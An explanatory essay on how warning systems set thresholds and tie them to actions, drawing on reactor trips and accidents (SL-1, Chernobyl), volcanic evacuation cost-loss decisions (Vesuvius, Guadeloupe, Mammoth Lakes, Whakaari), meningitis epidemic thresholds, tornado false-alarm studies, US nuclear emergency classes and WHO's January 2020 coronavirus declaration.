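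Reactors are controllable because a few neutrons come late. Out of every 10,000, about 65 are *delayed neutrons*, which fragments of the split atoms release about 13 seconds later on average. In normal operation the reaction cannot continue without them, so they are what MIT course notes call the "rate-determining step". They lengthen the average generation from a ten-thousandth to about a twelfth of a second. With the same 0.1 per cent excess, the period becomes 83 seconds, and power grows by 1.2 per cent in a second.

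This protection disappears if the excess reactivity reaches about 0.65 per cent, the share of neutrons that are delayed. The immediate neutrons can then sustain the reaction alone, and the reactor is *prompt critical*. *Stable Period Equation*, part of a US Department of Energy handbook, explains that the period shortens steadily as reactivity rises, with no sudden change at exactly this point. But beyond it, power can multiply in thousandths of a second.

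The time between a power trip and the analytical limit depends heavily on the reactor's period. Power takes 6.6 seconds to rise from a setpoint of 109 per cent to a limit of 118 per cent when the period is 83 seconds, but only 0.008 seconds when the period is 0.1 seconds, which is far less time than the control rods need to fall. Lowering the setpoint would not solve this. If the shutdown took two seconds, power at the shorter period would grow about 500 million-fold in that time, so the trip would have to act at two billionths of the limit.

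Some reactors therefore also trip when the period becomes too short, regardless of power. Like North Anna's 25 per cent trip, this trip is especially useful during start-up.

A 1959 accident at the Sodium Reactor Experiment in California shows why a warning based on power level alone is not enough. That July, the reactor's power rose from about 4 to 14 megawatts before a rapid shutdown. Its shortest period, the time power takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7, was about 7.5 seconds, according to *Analysis of SRE Power Excursion of July 13, 1959*. That was slow enough for a shutdown to work, but an automatic shutdown set at 109 per cent of rated power would not have triggered, because power reached only 70 per cent.

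### SL-1: when no trip is fast enough

A trip on the period still needs time for the rods to fall. At SL-1, a small US Army prototype reactor in Idaho, power grew far too fast for that. On 3 January 1961, three operators were reconnecting the central control rod to its drive while the reactor was shut down. They had to lift the rod by hand and were instructed to raise it no more than four inches. The chain reaction could start at about 14 to 16 inches, which left a margin of at least ten inches, but no physical stop kept them from lifting the rod past the four-inch limit.

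The danger point had also been moving closer to the permitted height. *Some Aspects of the WTR and SL-1 Accidents* (Tardiff, 1962) reports that the central rod alone could start the reaction at 19.2 inches early in the life of the core, but at 14.3 inches by September 1960. Boron strips that absorbed neutrons had corroded, and some of the boron was missing. Engineers added another absorber, cadmium, in November, but they did not measure the central rod's critical height again.

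The control rods had also failed to move properly 84 times in about 4,300 recorded movements, and 33 cases of slow or sticking rods came in the last two months before the accident. The crew was used to small problems with the rods, and nobody told the Atomic Energy Commission that the problems were becoming more frequent. Investigators concluded that one of the men had raised the central rod to about 20 inches. It may have stuck and then come free, but nobody knows why he lifted it so far.

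The reactor became prompt critical, with a period of about four milliseconds. *The SL-1 disaster* (Touran, 2022) gives its peak power as about 20 gigawatts, more than 6,000 times its design power of three megawatts. At that period, power takes about 35 milliseconds to grow from three megawatts to 20 gigawatts. Even an instant trip would have been useless, because the other four rods were already in the core and a man was holding the fifth.

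The fuel heated up and boiled the water around it, and steam replaced some of the water that slows neutrons down. Slow neutrons split uranium more easily, so with fewer of them the chain reaction died away. This is *physical feedback*, in which the surge causes the change that ends it, without a sensor, a decision or a moving control rod.

But the feedback acted too late to save any of the three crew members. The steam drove the water above the core into the lid with a pressure of up to 10,000 pounds per square inch, and the reactor vessel jumped about nine feet, according to General Electric's *Final Report of SL-1 Recovery Operation* (1962).

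How well feedback protects people depends on how soon it acts and what else it does. The Spert Project's *Quarterly Technical Report* (1962) describes experiments in which water that was already close to boiling formed steam sooner, which lowered the peak power and the total energy released but caused larger swings in power afterwards. TRIGA research reactors use fuel that weakens the reaction as it heats up, even before the water boils. IAEA training material explains that operators can deliberately make these reactors prompt critical for a brief pulse.

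SL-1 also led designers to make such surges harder to start. Touran's examples are drives that limit how fast a control rod can move and cores in which withdrawing any single rod is not enough to start the chain reaction.

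## Weighing false alarms against late ones

Reactor designers can make both false and missed automatic shutdowns rarer by using several sensors and triggering a shutdown when a set number of them agree. Officials facing a restless volcano or a new outbreak rarely have that option, so they have to decide how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one late alarm.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that acting costs C and that, if the danger arrives, having acted avoids a loss of L. People who act pay C whatever happens. People who wait pay nothing if the danger stays away and L if it arrives, so on average they pay P × L, where P is the probability that it arrives. Acting is cheaper on average when:

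P > C ÷ L

For example, a fruit grower who can protect a €10,000 crop from frost for €500 should do so whenever the chance of frost is above 5 per cent.

A few officials usually decide by judgement whether to evacuate, according to *Probabilistic eruption forecasting and the call for an evacuation* (Marzocchi and Woo, 2007). *Principles of volcanic risk metrics* (Marzocchi and Woo, 2009) used the rule to calculate a threshold for Vesuvius, near Naples.

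Marzocchi and Woo first needed a value for saving a life, and they took it from what the authorities were already willing to pay. Families in the red zone, the area to evacuate before an eruption, could get €30,000, or about €8,600 a person, to move away for good. A long-term resident had roughly a 1 per cent chance of dying in an eruption, so the authorities were paying about €860,000 for each life they could expect to save. Marzocchi and Woo rounded this down to €800,000.

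For every 1,000 residents, the calculation is:

- **Cost:** a three-month evacuation costs about €8 million. This is €8,000 each, roughly what the average Italian produced in three months.
- **Loss avoided:** if the eruption comes, the evacuation saves about 100 lives, worth €80 million. Avalanches of hot gas and rock would cover 10 to 20 per cent of the area, and some people would not have left in time.
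- **Threshold:** 8 ÷ 80 = 10 per cent.

The threshold depends heavily on the value assigned to a life, and Marzocchi and Woo treat the figure they use as a minimum. Doubling it would halve the threshold from 10 to 5 per cent.

Many volcanologists would want to be much surer than this. In exercises near Naples and Auckland, some called for evacuation only when an eruption was reasonably likely. Marzocchi and Woo point out that waiting protects a scientist from blame for a false alarm, while a resident may find even a 5 per cent chance of a deadly flow intolerable.

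### Why a good policy produces mostly false alarms

If officials evacuate as soon as the probability reaches 10 per cent, about nine in ten evacuations will be false alarms. The greater the loss compared with the cost, the higher this share becomes:

| Decision | Cost per person | Chance that acting saves a person's life if the danger arrives | Threshold | False alarms at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
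| Evacuate the Vesuvius red zone | €8,000 | 10% | 10% | 9 in 10 |
| Evacuate a small area that a flow may cover completely | €8,000 | 100% | 1% | 99 in 100 |
| Close Mount Ontake for a day | $100 | 4% | 1 in 4,000 | 3,999 in 4,000 |

The last row comes from *Stochastic Modeling of Past Volcanic Crises*, in which Woo examines the 2014 eruption in Japan. He values a lost day's hiking at about $100 and a life at $10 million. The eruption killed about a fifth of the hikers on the mountain, and hikers were exposed for about a fifth of the day, so the chance that an eruption that day would kill a given hiker was about 4 per cent. Closing the mountain was therefore worthwhile if the chance of an eruption that day was above 1 in 4,000, or about 2.3 per cent over three months.

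These shares apply when the probability is right at the threshold. Sometimes the probability will jump well above the threshold before anyone can act, and then fewer alarms will be false. People can tell little about whether a policy is good from its share of false alarms unless they also know how much harm a false alarm or a late one does. Observatories may be too reluctant to raise alerts, since they did not change the alert level in anticipation of about four in five of the eruptions that Winson and colleagues studied, although poor monitoring was often part of the reason.

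People tend to judge a warning by what happened next, which Woo calls *outcome bias*. Officials may face an inquiry over a reasonable evacuation that proved unnecessary, as governments did over unused H1N1 vaccine, while nobody investigates a decision to wait that turned out well by luck.

The rule can also help officials decide whom to move first and whether to wait for more information. Frail people are more likely to die in an eruption, so their evacuation threshold is lower. If an evacuation would save 20 per cent of them instead of 10, officials should move them when the probability of an eruption reaches 5 per cent.

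Suppose the probability has passed the threshold, but officials are tempted to wait a day for the next scientific bulletin. If the threat is as likely to fall as to rise, then under Marzocchi and Woo's formula, evacuating now is better if a day's delay would trap more than an extra 10 per cent of residents. If the threat is four times as likely to rise as to fall, the figure drops to 2.5 per cent. Marzocchi and Woo think it would usually be better to evacuate at once around Naples, where traffic could block the roads.

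### Where the rule weakens

Applying the rule requires a probability, and experts may disagree about it enough to change the decision. If one scientist puts the chance of an eruption at 2 per cent and another at 40, they will still disagree about whether a threshold of 10 per cent has been passed. But they only have to agree on whether the chance is above 10 per cent, not on whether the volcano will erupt. Where nobody knows which part of a volcanic field will erupt, officials also need a probability for each place. *Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support* (Wild, Bebbington and colleagues, 2023) examines this problem for Auckland.

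A second weakness is that the rule adds up costs and losses that fall on different people. Marzocchi and Woo suggest that giving evacuees food or an allowance lowers the cost of an evacuation, and so the threshold. This aid shifts cost from evacuees to taxpayers, which may be fairer but leaves the total about the same. A farmer who loses a herd and an official who fears an inquiry would also choose different thresholds, even if they agreed on the probability.

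The rule also ignores how each decision affects later ones. A false alarm may make people less willing to leave next time, and that should count as part of the harm it does. How much it should count depends on whether false alarms really make people ignore later warnings.

### Guadeloupe, 1976

La Soufrière, a volcano on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, normally had about 15 recorded earthquakes a month, but by March 1976 it had about 600. On 8 July it exploded unexpectedly, and about 25,000 people fled without an official order, according to the timeline in *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77* (Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues, 2014). Nearly all had returned by 22 July.

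Scientists disagreed about whether magma was rising or groundwater had merely turned to steam. Haroun Tazieff, who ran the volcano observatories of a Paris research institute, saw no sign of magma and expected clear warnings before any dangerous eruption. On 10 August John Tomblin, who headed a seismic research unit in Trinidad, estimated a 25 per cent chance that magma was present and, if it was, a 50 per cent chance that it would cause a large eruption. Together these give a 12.5 per cent chance of a large eruption caused by magma.

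Two days later, some scientists reported that 40 per cent of the ash was fresh glass, which would mean new magma was near the surface. On 15 August the prefect, who represented the French government, ordered the full evacuation of the danger area. By that evening 73,600 people had left, including 33,600 who had moved out over the previous three days. About 2,000 refused to go. The next day, the prefect said there was a 1 in 10,000 chance that nothing would happen.

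Tazieff came back at the end of August and said people could safely return to work during the day. In mid-September the institute's new director Claude Allègre and a colleague concluded in an official report that the evidence ruled out any optimistic interpretation. Scientists argued about it in newspapers and on television, and in October the institute removed Tazieff from his post.

Researchers later traced the supposedly fresh glass to deposits from an eruption in about 1530. In November an international committee advised that people could return, but endorsed the decision to evacuate. La Soufrière produced 26 explosions of steam and old rock over about eight months, but no major eruption, and nobody died.

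The evacuation officially ended on 15 December, four months after the order. Some later accounts, including *Challenges of Volcanic Crises on Small Islands States* (Komorowski, Morin and colleagues, 2017), give six months, and *Scientists' views about lay perceptions of volcanic hazard and risk* gives nine, but neither figure fits the dated timeline. Many people regained some access earlier, because officials allowed daytime work in most of the area from 6 September and opened several towns day and night from 4 October.

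Hincks and colleagues put the cost at about $342 million in 1976 dollars, or about $4,600 per evacuee. Phillipson, Sobradelo and Gottsmann (2013), in *Global volcanic unrest in the 21st century*, give about $300 million for the whole crisis and attribute 90 per cent of it to the evacuation and recovery. They rightly suggest that a correct forecast would have avoided almost all of this cost, but nobody in August 1976 had a reliable way to make one.

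Tomblin's 12.5 per cent is just above the Vesuvius threshold. The comparison is rough because that threshold comes from another volcano and another period, but it shows that a scientist could have agreed with Tazieff that a major eruption was unlikely and still have supported the evacuation.

Hincks and colleagues later tried to work out what the probability should have been. In 2007 they asked seven volcanologists questions such as how likely magma was to cause certain kinds of earthquake, and combined the answers in a *Bayesian belief network*, a model that links hidden causes to observable signs and updates the probabilities with new evidence. They gave it only observations available at the time, including the mistaken report of glass.

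For 31 August 1976, the model gives a 50 per cent chance of no eruption in the next three months and a roughly 40 per cent chance of a magmatic eruption. That second chance stayed high until the end of November. This supports the evacuation even if the estimate was four times too high, and gives some support to keeping people away for months. But the experts knew more about volcanoes than anyone did in 1976, and some knew the Guadeloupe case well. There were also only seven of them, which is close to the minimum for this method. Hincks and colleagues accept that some of their probabilities may be too high.

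The decision to evacuate was defensible, but Komorowski and colleagues write that officials did not fully consider the social risks of moving people. In May the French president had asked for a policy of zero risk, under which almost any chance of an eruption would justify an evacuation. The port of Basse-Terre was already losing banana exports to Pointe-à-Pitre, and the evacuation sped up its decline. Some islanders still believe that politicians exaggerated the danger to justify the shift to Pointe-à-Pitre.

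A false alarm can also be hard to identify. Unrest at Rabaul in Papua New Guinea from 1983 to 1985 cost more than $22 million, according to Phillipson and colleagues, but the volcano did not erupt until ten years later. An alarm that was false for planning the next few months was still valid for deciding where to build a hospital.

### Mammoth Lakes, 1982

Guadeloupe's costs came from an evacuation, but a warning without one can also be expensive. Mammoth Lakes is a ski resort at the edge of Long Valley, a large volcanic depression in California. Four strong earthquakes struck the area in May 1980, and scientists found that the ground had risen by almost a foot since the previous summer.

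In May 1982 the USGS issued a notice for Long Valley, the lowest of its three levels of hazard statement at the time. According to the USGS, a notice was for evidence too weak to suggest that anything was imminent. A watch meant that a potentially catastrophic event might happen within months or years, and a warning predicted the event's time, place and size.

Residents learned of the plan from a newspaper headline just before the Memorial Day weekend, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A volcano near Mammoth Lakes didn't erupt in 1982* (2022). Many were angry and did not believe it. Tourists stayed away, the housing market collapsed and the town fell into an economic depression, according to Sacramento State's *Geology 140* course page. The notice was probably not the only cause, since the United States was also in a deep recession and several damaging earthquakes had just hit the area.

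In January 1983 a large swarm of earthquakes nearly led scientists to raise the notice to a watch. In 1984 the USGS scrapped the three levels and distinguished only between formal and informal alerts, as the Los Angeles Times' *Volcanic Hazard Downgraded at Mammoth* reported the next year. An uncertain early sign no longer produced a public hazard statement that could frighten visitors. The change also left the agency with no formal way to tell people that the danger had increased but was still low.

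The USGS says it later brought graded levels back to Long Valley, with five levels in 1991 and four colours in 1997. Under the 2002 version, even moderate-to-strong unrest stayed within Green, which meant no immediate risk, so scientists could record and report early unrest without changing the colour that visitors saw. Yellow was a watch, Orange a warning and Red an eruption in progress. Yellow expired 14 days after activity fell below its threshold, Orange after seven days and Red after one.

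### Measuring the trade: meningitis in Africa

Epidemics of meningitis, an infection of the lining of the brain, recur in a belt of countries south of the Sahara. Researchers can test warning levels on past records because enough districts have had enough epidemics. Health workers need an early signal because vaccines take time to deliver and then one to two weeks to protect people, but a false alarm may use up vaccine that another district needs.

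In the 1990s WHO recommended mass vaccination when a district averaged 15 new cases a week per 100,000 people over two weeks. Leake, Kone and colleagues (2002), in *Early detection and response to meningococcal disease epidemics in sub-Saharan Africa*, tested this rule on 174 districts in seven countries during the 1997 season. They defined an epidemic as at least 100 cases per 100,000 people from January to May:

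| | Epidemic | No epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold crossed | 64 | 5 |
| Threshold not crossed | 2 | 103 |

The threshold detected 97 per cent of epidemics (its *sensitivity*) and correctly gave no alarm in 95 per cent of districts without an epidemic (its *specificity*). Only 7 per cent of its alarms were false.

A threshold can detect every epidemic and still raise the alarm too late. *Timely detection of meningococcal meningitis epidemics in Africa* (Lewis, Nathan and colleagues, 2001) used clinic records from 41 areas of Mali to see how much time lower thresholds would give. Thresholds of five and ten weekly cases per 100,000 people both detected every epidemic. The median time from crossing the threshold to the peak was five weeks for the threshold of five and three weeks for the threshold of ten. Two extra weeks could decide whether a vaccination campaign protects people before the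 peak. However, the lower threshold always produces at least as many false alarms as the higher one.

WHO adopted two warning levels for meningitis in 2000. At the *alert threshold*, health workers investigate, confirm which bacterium is responsible and prepare. At the *epidemic threshold*, they vaccinate. The alert threshold was originally five weekly cases per 100,000 people. The epidemic threshold was normally 15, but ten where the risk was higher, for example where there had been no epidemic for several years. In 2014 WHO lowered the two levels to three and ten, after a new vaccine had sharply reduced the type of meningitis that caused most large epidemics.

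### Do false alarms make people ignore later ones?

In Aesop's fable, a shepherd boy raises so many false alarms about a wolf that nobody comes when a real one appears. The best evidence for such a *cry-wolf effect* comes from American tornado warnings, because about three in four are false alarms and the share varies from place to place.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in places where more of the recent warnings had been false, after allowing for other differences. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of false alarms, a typical difference between places, went with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries. The effect was about as large as that of warning time, so forecasters would not clearly save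 lives by accepting more false alarms to warn earlier, or by warning later to reduce false alarms.

This is a large effect, but the study did not observe whether people took shelter, and places with many false alarms may also differ in ways the comparison missed. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found that a county's false-alarm rate did not predict whether they took protective action. Residents did not know their county's rate and thought warnings were more accurate than they were. People who believed there were more false alarms were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. However, the survey relied on self-reports, and people may exaggerate how carefully they respond.

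An experiment can separate the effect of false alarms from that of other local differences. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked volunteers to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated brought a large penalty if they froze. A computer gave advice, and its false alarm rate differed between groups. Very high and very low rates both led to worse decisions, but a small reduction made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the advice helped more, as volunteers then followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

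Evidence from hurricanes also suggests that a few false alarms do little harm. In 1996 officials in South Carolina told coastal residents to leave before Hurricanes Bertha and Fran, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina. Dow and Cutter surveyed residents for *Crying Wolf* (1998) and found that the earlier false alarm was not a significant factor in their later decisions about whether to leave. But residents could see on television how close the storms had come. A false alarm about a danger nobody can see may damage trust more.

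The effect also matters more for some decisions than others. Taking shelter from a tornado takes only a few minutes, so lost trust may be the greatest harm from a false alarm. At Vesuvius, the evacuation would cost much more than the lost trust. Suppose one false alarm meant that the next evacuation saved 5 per cent fewer lives, and there was a 10 per cent chance of a real eruption while people still remembered the false alarm. Using Marzocchi and Woo's figures, this would add €400 to the €8,000 cost per resident and raise the threshold only from 10 to 10.5 per cent.

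Scientists' own views are also mixed. *Scientists' views about lay perceptions of volcanic hazard and risk* reports a survey in which 95 volcanologists in 25 countries said whether they thought too many warnings make people stop taking them seriously, and whether unnecessary warnings do more harm than good. Their answers to the two questions were only weakly related, so volcanologists who expected people to start ignoring warnings did not necessarily want fewer of them.

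### Making early alarms cheap

Officials can avoid much of the trade-off between false alarms and late ones by taking cheaper actions first. Marzocchi and Woo suggest putting emergency services on alert, arranging extra transport and shutting down dangerous equipment before an eruption is probable enough to justify an evacuation. Each action has its own threshold because the costs and benefits differ.

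Suppose that keeping buses and drivers on standby near Vesuvius costs €80 per resident. If an eruption comes, the faster evacuation saves one more resident in every 100, which is worth €8,000 per resident. The threshold for standby is 80 ÷ 8,000, or 1 per cent, a tenth of the threshold for evacuation. At that threshold, 99 out of 100 standbys would be false alarms, but together they would cost €7,920 per resident, slightly less than one needless evacuation.

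The two meningitis thresholds work in much the same way, since investigating a false alarm uses far less money and vaccine than a mass campaign. At Mammoth Lakes, the lowest level cost the issuing agency little but was expensive for others. It required no action, so tourists and home buyers decided for themselves what it meant. An early level is more likely to keep costs low if people already know what it does and does not require.

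## Tying each level to an action and to someone who must take it

When a reactor passes its trip setting, the control rods drop within seconds and nobody has to decide anything. Most other warning levels need a person to respond. How long that takes depends on how much is left for that person to decide:

| Arrangement | Example | Who decides | Time from signal to action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic action | Reactor trip | Nobody at the time | A few seconds |
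| Officer with a written rule | US nuclear emergency | A designated person at the plant | Up to 15 minutes to declare, and 15 more to notify the authorities |
| Committee that advises | WHO in January 2020 | The director-general, after hearing the committee | Eight days from the first meeting to the declaration |

In the American nuclear industry, machines shut the reactor down and people decide whether to warn the public. An unnecessary shutdown loses some electricity, but an unnecessary evacuation can kill frail people, so there is good reason to have someone look at the evidence before ordering an evacuation, even though that is slower.

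### The four nuclear emergency classes

In the US Code of Federal Regulations, *Emergency Planning and Preparedness for Production and Utilization Facilities* sets four classes of emergency for nuclear plants: unusual event, alert, site area emergency and general emergency. Each plant has a list of *emergency action levels*, the observable conditions that put it in a class. These include radiation measurements, armed attacks and instrument readings such as the pressure inside the containment building.

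The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, publishes a model list of conditions for each emergency level (NEI 2012). Many of them concern the three barriers between the fuel and the public: the metal cladding, the cooling system and the containment building. Damage or a threat to either the cladding or the cooling system means an alert. Damage or a threat to any two of the three barriers means a site area emergency. The level rises to a general emergency when two barriers have failed and the third has failed or may fail.

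Loss of electricity for the safety equipment is another example, and it can take a plant through all four classes:

| Class | State of the power supply | What the plant's staff do | What the public does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | No power from the grid for 15 minutes | Notify the authorities | Nothing |
| Alert | Only one source left for 15 minutes | Also open a technical support centre at the plant | Usually nothing |
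| Site area emergency | No power from the grid or generators for 15 minutes | Also open a facility to coordinate with the authorities | Follow instructions if sirens sound |
| General emergency | As above, and power is unlikely to return within hours or the core is not being cooled properly | Also recommend evacuation or shelter | Evacuate, shelter or take other steps as officials direct |

The Arizona Emergency Information Network's *Emergency Classification Levels* (2022), a one-page sheet, sets out the public's part and describes even an alert as a minor problem. The two lower emergency classes therefore let a plant call in help early without frightening its neighbours, which the notice at Mammoth Lakes failed to do.

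Once the instruments show that a plant has passed an action level, its staff have 15 minutes to assess the situation and declare the emergency. They may not use the 15 minutes as a grace period to fix the problem and avoid declaring. They may delay the declaration to take urgent safety measures, but only if state and local authorities would still have time to protect the public.

After the declaration, the staff have 15 minutes to notify those authorities. The eCFR requires them to tell the NRC immediately afterwards, and no more than an hour after the declaration. Sirens and other alerts should then be able to reach essentially everyone within about ten miles in about 15 minutes. If every step takes its full time and officials decide at once, people hear the warning about 45 minutes after the first clear reading. People then need time to leave, so the owner must also estimate how long an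 evacuation would take and update the estimate as the population grows.

The plant's staff recommend evacuation, and a governor or another official outside the plant decides whether to order it, according to the NRC's *Public Protective Actions During a General Emergency* (2025). This leaves the technical judgement to people who can read the instruments and the decision about a town to someone with authority over it. Papale wanted much the same split for volcanoes.

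Under NEI's model, the person in charge can declare an emergency that fits none of the conditions on the written list if the situation seems serious enough, but cannot decline to declare one because they think a listed condition is harmless. Owners cannot quietly relax the list, because state and local governments agree to the original and review it every year, and an owner who wants to replace the whole scheme needs the NRC's approval.

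The staff end an unusual event or an alert by confirming that the condition has gone and that no other action level applies. Under NEI's model, they close a general emergency and move to a recovery organisation instead of stepping down through the classes, because a damaged core needs attention for years. Officials outside the plant decide separately when residents may return.

#### Are 15 minutes too few?

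The time limit for notification comes from a 1975 study that assumed radioactive material could escape as little as 30 minutes after an accident began. The NRC now says that newer studies probably do not support this. In simulations of severe accidents at two American plants, every accident developed more slowly and released less radioactive material than earlier studies had calculated.

Thomas McKenna, who petitioned the NRC in 2020, argued that evacuations under its guidance might kill more people than the radiation would, especially among the elderly. A commenter on his petition suggested giving officials more time if it would help them make better decisions. In July 2025 the NRC agreed to consider these issues when it next wrote rules. A year later, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposed letting every type of reactor use a more flexible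 set of emergency planning rules, which had been limited mainly to small and advanced designs. According to the proposal, officials currently start protecting the public as soon as a plant declares a general emergency, but could instead weigh the actual conditions when there is ample time.

The case for allowing more time is much stronger for evacuating than for declaring an emergency. Declaring an emergency and telephoning the state takes almost no money or effort, and doing it quickly gives officials more time to consider an evacuation, which is expensive. A longer time limit for the declaration would mostly let the plant's staff put it off in the hope that the problem goes away.

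### Chernobyl: a limit with no shutdown attached

Written rules at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine required operators to keep enough control rods in the core to absorb at least as many neutrons as 15 standard rods. At 01:22:30 on 26 April 1986, during a test of the electricity supply to the pumps, the core held the equivalent of about eight, according to later calculations from the plant's records reported by Nuclear Engineering International. An operator pressed the emergency shutdown button 70 seconds later, and the reactor was destroyed within moments.

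The reserve had been below 15 since at least 01:00, according to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by the agency's nuclear safety advisers. That left more than 20 minutes to act, but the protection system did not measure the reserve, so no automatic shutdown followed. The operators probably did not know the figure either, because a computer about 50 metres from the control desk needed 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it, and it became unreliable during the test.

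They also misunderstood what the limit was for. They knew the reserve helped them keep the power even across a very large core, but not that it also affected how the reactor responded to steam. Steam had ended the power surge at SL-1, but at Chernobyl it increased the power, because graphite slowed the neutrons and the water mainly absorbed them. This effect grew stronger as operators withdrew the rods. With so few left in the core, a rise in power produced steam that raised the power further.

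An automatic shutdown at 15 rods might have prevented the accident, but only because it would have come early. Each shutdown rod had a length of graphite below it. When a fully withdrawn rod began to fall, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core, which briefly increased the reaction there. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in. The advisers think the late shutdown may have been the decisive cause of the final surge.

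Engineers had discovered this fault in 1983 at Ignalina, a plant of the same type in Lithuania. The chief design organisation told the other plants that it would restrict how far operators could withdraw the rods. It never imposed the restriction, and the matter seems to have been forgotten.

A limit that triggers nothing can also stay vague, because nobody has to settle when a reactor has crossed it. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, later disputed whether the reserve had been too low on the previous day. According to his account in Nuclear Engineering International, the computer's figure of 13.2 rods left out 12 partly inserted rods that belonged to the automatic controller. Engineers who connect a limit to an automatic shutdown have to decide beforehand which rods count.

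In 1986 Soviet experts told the investigators of the Chernobyl accident that operators were forbidden to run the reactor below 700 megawatts of heat for long. The investigators blamed the operators partly on that basis, but later learned that there had been no such rule. Their 1992 report shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design and to the organisations responsible for it.

### January 2020: a committee that could not agree

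WHO's Emergency Committee met on 22 January 2020 to consider a new coronavirus in Wuhan, China. Its members disagreed about whether the outbreak was an international emergency. China then announced that it was closing Wuhan's public transport, and Tedros, WHO's director-general, asked the committee to meet again the next day.

By then China had 557 confirmed cases, 17 of them fatal, and the virus was spreading between people. The committee was still divided, and its chair, Didier Houssin, said half the members wanted a declaration (Down To Earth, *'Neither severity, source nor extent of virus' transmission completely known yet'*, 2020). Tedros had the power to declare the emergency anyway, but he cited the division when he announced that he would not (The Star, *WHO says 'too early' to declare outbreak in China a global emergency*, 2020).

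In a reactor with four channels of sensors, two are enough to cause a shutdown. In January 2020 the committee split evenly, which was not enough for a declaration, so the alert stayed as it was and uncertainty counted against warning. Neither rule is right for every hazard, but a scheme should state whether a tie raises the alert.

Several committee members thought it was too early to declare an emergency because they could only choose between a full emergency and nothing (WHO, 2020). The committee reasonably asked WHO to consider an intermediate level, which the doubtful members could have accepted. But when governments amended the International Health Regulations in 2024, they added a level above the emergency instead of one below it.

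When the committee met again on 30 January, it agreed that the outbreak was an emergency, and Tedros declared one the same day. China now had 7,711 confirmed cases, nearly 14 times as many as a week earlier. Confirmed cases were doubling in less than two days, although some of the increase came from more testing. Another 18 countries had 83 cases between them, according to WHO's *Statement on the second meeting* (2020). The committee believed that countries could still interrupt the spread.

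The Independent Panel, which reviewed the response to COVID-19 for WHO's members, concluded in 2021 that WHO could have declared the emergency on 22 January. It was at least as critical of what governments did next, and called February 2020 a lost month in which many of them waited to see what would happen. They acted only after WHO described the outbreak as a pandemic on 11 March, nearly six weeks after the declaration, even though the declaration was the formal alarm and the word "pandemic" had no legal force at the time.

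Tedros had made a similar defence of WHO in April 2020, when he said that the world should have listened to the declaration in January. This is a strong reply to the charge that WHO's eight-day delay caused the pandemic. Countries such as South Korea and Vietnam did act early, so the information was good enough to use. WHO's delay still mattered, because cases could double several times in a week, but many governments then delayed for much longer.

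The declaration also required very little of governments. WHO advised them to find and isolate cases, trace contacts and encourage social distancing, but this advice was not binding. They were legally required to share information. A government that held up travellers or goods for more than 24 hours, for example by closing its border, also had to send WHO its reasons within 48 hours. No government had to explain a failure to prepare.

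Governments are unlikely to let WHO order them to close schools, but they could pass national laws requiring their own ministries to take specific steps within a week of a WHO declaration, such as checking stocks of protective equipment and expanding testing. The declaration would then trigger these steps automatically, as declaring phase 6 triggered the vaccine contracts tied to it.

### Whakaari: a level with no action attached

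Whakaari, also called White Island, is a volcano off the coast of New Zealand that tourists used to visit by boat and helicopter. On 18 November 2019 the monitoring service GeoNet raised its alert level from 1 to 2, the highest level for a volcano that is not erupting. Tours continued, and on 9 December the volcano erupted with 47 people on the island. Twenty-two of them died, and most of the others suffered severe burns.

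Level 2 described moderate to heightened unrest and carried no instruction to stay away. GeoNet warned in its bulletins that eruptions might be more likely than usual, but it also said that current activity posed no direct hazard to visitors. White Island Tours, the main operator, told customers that it ran trips at various alert levels. Each company decided for itself whether to go, and lost money if it cancelled.

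It was also unclear who could have stopped all the tours. A family owned the island through a company, Whakaari Management, which sold access to the tour operators. No local council covered the island, so a government minister was formally responsible for it. The workplace regulator, WorkSafe, oversaw adventure tourism, and an independent review later found that WorkSafe had not done this properly on the island.

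WorkSafe charged 13 organisations and people with safety offences in 2020:

| Defendant | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Five tour and helicopter companies | Pleaded guilty |
| GNS Science, which runs GeoNet | Pleaded guilty to a charge about the safety of helicopter pilots it hired |
| National Emergency Management Agency | Judge dismissed the charge in 2022 |
| Two companies that arranged tours | Judge dismissed the charges in 2023 |
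| Three brothers who owned the island | Judge dismissed the charges in 2023 |
| Whakaari Management | Convicted in 2023, but the High Court quashed the conviction in February 2025 |

The dispute over Whakaari Management was about control. Judge Evangelos Thomas found that the company, which profited from the tours, should have obtained expert advice on the risk. On appeal, Justice Simon Moore held that it had only granted access to the land and did not manage what happened there, so it did not have the legal duty it had been convicted of breaching. On that view, the responsibility lay with the companies that took people to the crater, which also had the most immediate reason to keep running tours.

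A rule that closed the island at Level 2 would have saved the visitors, but it might still have been too lax. With Woo's values for Mount Ontake ($100 for a lost outing and $10 million for a life) and Whakaari's death rate of 47 per cent, a visit is not worthwhile if the chance of an eruption during it exceeds about 1 in 47,000. For a one-hour visit, that is roughly one eruption every five years, and Whakaari had also erupted in 2012, 2013 and 2016. Some tourists would knowingly accept more risk for a rare experience, but they cannot learn the risk from an alert level.

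### Checks for any scheme

A reader can test a warning scheme by looking for the answers to these questions in its published rules:

1. **Can the person responsible see the reading in time?** If a measurement takes a month to produce, that month is part of the response time.
2. **Who declares the level?** The rules should name a post, with a deputy for nights and holidays. It is a bad sign if the person would lose money or status by declaring.
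3. **What happens if they miss the deadline or cannot agree?** If the answer is that everything carries on as before, delay is the easiest choice.
4. **What must each person then do?** "Review the situation" is weak unless the rules also say by when, and what will stay on hold until the review is finished.
5. **Who can make them do it?** Look for a law, a contract or a machine. If there is only advice, ask what happened the last time someone ignored it.
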